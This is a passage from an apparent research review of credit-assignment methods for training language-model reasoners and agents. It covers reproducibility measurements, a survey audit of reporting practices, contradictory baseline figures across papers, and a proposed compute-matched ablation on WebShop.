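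Matteson looked at tokens where the model gave two options nearly equal probability. The program sampled a few continuations of each option and took the difference in success rate as the token's credit. It did this three times with the same random seeds, twice from the saved decoding state and once from the text.

With Qwen2.5-7B and four continuations per option, the two runs from the saved state differed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero at 15.1% of the tokens where at least one run gave nonzero credit. The run from the text differed from the first saved-state run at 33.8% of those tokens. Across six settings and three models, feeding the text back in increased the rate of disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points.

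Most of these changes were to or from zero. Only 3.9% of the credits from text had the opposite sign, compared with 1.1% in the repeated saved-state run. The average shift was −0.011, which is consistent with zero, so methods that average over many tokens should be largely unaffected.

Selecting individual tokens by their credit is less reliable. Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Of the tokens selected in either of two runs, 84% were selected in both when the two runs started from a saved state, and 68% when one started from text. With 16 continuations per option, these shares rose to 96% and 90%. When Matteson switched to software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three runs gave identical credits at each of the 395 tokens tested.

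These percentages measure reproducibility more than accuracy. The three runs shared their seeds, so without rounding differences they would have matched exactly. When the success rate is near 50%, four continuations per option give the credit a standard error of about 0.35 from sampling alone, so a repeat with new seeds would also disagree often. The results don't suggest that the credit from text is further from the true effect. Matteson ran the text version only once, so its reproducibility is unknown. The practical lesson is to repeat the measurement before trusting any single token's credit. Changes in the environment between branches are a worse problem, because their effect may not average to zero.

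### What 42 papers report

Zhang's survey covers 69 papers and audits the full text of 42 of them. Fifteen of the 42 are about reasoning, 23 are wholly or partly about agents, and four are about groups of agents. They are not a random sample, so the counts describe only these papers.

| What the paper reports | Papers out of 42 |
| --- | --- |
| A matched comparison with credit for whole trajectories | 40 |
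| A test that removes or changes the credit rule | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for every method | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| A measured cost for the credit calculation | 21, plus 2 with a substitute measure |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Two researchers independently coded another part of the audit and agreed on 88.5% of the labels, but that check did not cover these counts.

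Nearly every paper tests its credit rule, but fewer than half fully match the budget across the methods they compare, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Another seven papers repeat only the evaluation, which measures random variation in testing but not in training. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning repeats the training, compared with nine of the other 27.

It takes many training runs to distinguish a small lead from noise. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, as is typical of published WebShop results, each method needs 18 runs for a 2-point lead to equal two standard errors of the difference. Papers that repeat training often use three runs.

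An earlier version of the survey listed the gains the papers reported. Zhang removed the list because the models, data, budgets and graders differed too much between papers to rank the results.

### Why the hindsight scores are hard to rank

HCAPO, RELACE and GraphHCA seem easier to compare because all three papers use ALFWorld, WebShop and the same two sizes of Qwen2.5, but these benchmarks cover a narrow range of tasks. Chakrabarti and Indurthi stop attempts after 50 steps on ALFWorld and 15 on WebShop, well below the average number of steps for coding agents. Their prompts also list the actions available at each step, so the agent mostly chooses from that list. Scoring such a choice may be much easier than scoring a command or code that the agent had to write itself.

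Many of the baseline figures are copied from other papers. In the HCAPO paper, Tan and colleagues took theirs from the GiGPO paper and one other. In the RELACE paper, Chakrabarti and Indurthi took the GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO figures from Cheng and colleagues, and the HCAPO figures from Tan and colleagues. This leads to contradictory rankings. With the 1.5B model on WebShop, HCAPO beats GRPO by almost 12 points in the HCAPO paper but trails it by nearly three in the RELACE paper, where GRPO also leads with the 7B model.

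Neither table shows whether HCAPO's hindsight weights help, because the competing figures come from different training runs, possibly with different software versions and amounts of tuning. Copying figures also introduces errors. Chakrabarti and Indurthi's table puts PPO's scores for four of the six ALFWorld task types under the wrong headings. For example, it gives 40.5% for cleaning tasks, but Tan and colleagues' table gives 57.1% for cleaning and 40.5% for examining an object. The overall averages are not affected.

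Chakrabarti and Indurthi compare learning curves for RELACE and GiGPO, but some of the GiGPO curves come from a single run, and the two methods use different discounts.

### Equal computation and null results

Finer credit takes computing time that a developer could use for more attempts with uniform credit. Zhang, whose search runs to July 2026, found no paper that systematically answers which is better for a fixed amount of computing time. Zhang expects finer credit to compare more favourably as trajectories get longer, but calls this a conjecture.

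Even when a method adds little computation, the difference is still relevant. In one of Chakrabarti and Indurthi's timing runs on WebShop, RELACE's scoring took 6.85 seconds per iteration, and generating 128 attempts took 49.16 seconds. If we ignore the slightly longer update, GRPO could generate about 18 more attempts in the time RELACE spends scoring, which is nine per prompt instead of eight. In the ECPO experiments on ALFWorld, each extra attempt per group raised GiGPO's score by about three points on average. A ninth attempt would probably add less, but the gain could still match a lead of a point or two.

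VinePPO has a better comparison because its experiments included training time. It still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner, but the experiments didn't test whether GRPO with many more attempts would have done as well. Savings in one part of training also may not carry over to the total. For example, Zhang's CARL updates only on actions where the policy was uncertain. It matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates, but it did not necessarily need 72% fewer attempts.

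Credit methods can also change how much computation the trained agent uses. Yin and colleagues report that the 32B agent trained with Self-Credit took 39.4 turns per question on BrowseComp-Plus, about the same as the 40.8 for an agent with summaries and uniform credit. Its ten-point lead therefore did not come from longer searches. The corresponding 8B agents took 37.9 and 13.4 turns, respectively, so extra searching may explain part of the gain at that size. But more turns don't guarantee a better score, since a competing method took 62.6 turns with the 8B model and scored no higher than uniform credit.

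Yin and colleagues also tested Self-Credit with the cited turns chosen at random. It then scored only 1.7 points above uniform credit with summaries for the 32B model, and 0.4 points above it for the 8B model. Uneven credit therefore made almost no difference to scores unless it went to suitable turns. This result is better evidence for Self-Credit than its lead over GRPO.

In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, GiGPO left the model worse than it was before training. On GAIA, a test of research questions on the live web, a small Gemma 4 model scored 23.4% before training, 34.3% after GRPO and 13.3% after GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO beat GRPO with the 32B model but fell slightly behind it with the 8B model. The 8B agent trained with GiGPO took only 6.7 turns and never opened a document that the benchmark marks as relevant, while the GRPO agent opened one for a quarter of the questions.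 GiGPO's discount favours short routes to success, which may have taught the agent to stop too early. Yin and colleagues were testing a rival method, so they had less reason to tune GiGPO, but their results show that its gains on ALFWorld and WebShop don't necessarily carry over to other tasks.

Uniform credit has been enough to train a prominent reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, which was released in 2025 and learned through GRPO with rewards for correct answers. Groups that include researchers at Meta (Yin and colleagues), Microsoft (Tao and colleagues) and Tencent (Tan and colleagues) have tested methods for finer credit on open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The papers show what these companies are investigating, but not how they train their own products.

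### Separating credit from computation and information

When one method outperforms another, extra information is harder to rule out as the cause than extra computation. TRACE scores every turn by the likelihood of the correct answer, while GRPO uses only whether the final answer was right. TRACE can therefore learn from a group in which every attempt failed, even if it credits the wrong turns. When SDPO's credits were averaged, its lead over GRPO also came from extra information.

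One experiment could separate these explanations by training the same model in four ways, with the same tasks, discount and optimiser:

| Version | Credit for each turn | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | GRPO credit, with extra attempts until the computing time is equal | Equal computation |
| Averaged | The method's credit, averaged over all tokens in the attempt | The extra information about the attempt as a whole |
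| Shuffled | The method's credits, randomly reassigned among the attempt's turns | The same unevenness, in the wrong places |
| Full | The method's credits in their proper places | Everything |

If the full version beats the averaged one, it matters which turn gets the credit. If the averaged version beats the uniform one, the extra information helps more than the extra attempts. Uneven credit also adds noise, and the gap between the shuffled and averaged versions measures how much that noise reduces performance.

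WebShop would be a practical place to start. Its pages are deterministic, so a program can restore any state by repeating the clicks. Chakrabarti and Indurthi's timing run took 86 seconds per iteration, or 4.8 hours for 200 iterations, on eight GPUs. Running each version eighteen times would take about two weeks in total on the same machine, if the other versions are about as fast.

The same setup could test whether the credits measure actual effects. For each of a few hundred turns, the program would restore the state, try the original action and several alternatives, and finish the task 64 times after each. It would then compare the measured advantages with the method's credits, and repeat the measurement to check its consistency. Zhu and colleagues' credits would be a good place to start, because GraphHCA's formula assumes deterministic transitions, which WebShop has. Results from attempts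 of at most 15 steps might not hold for coding agents, so the experiment would need repeating on longer tasks in an environment that can save and reload its state.
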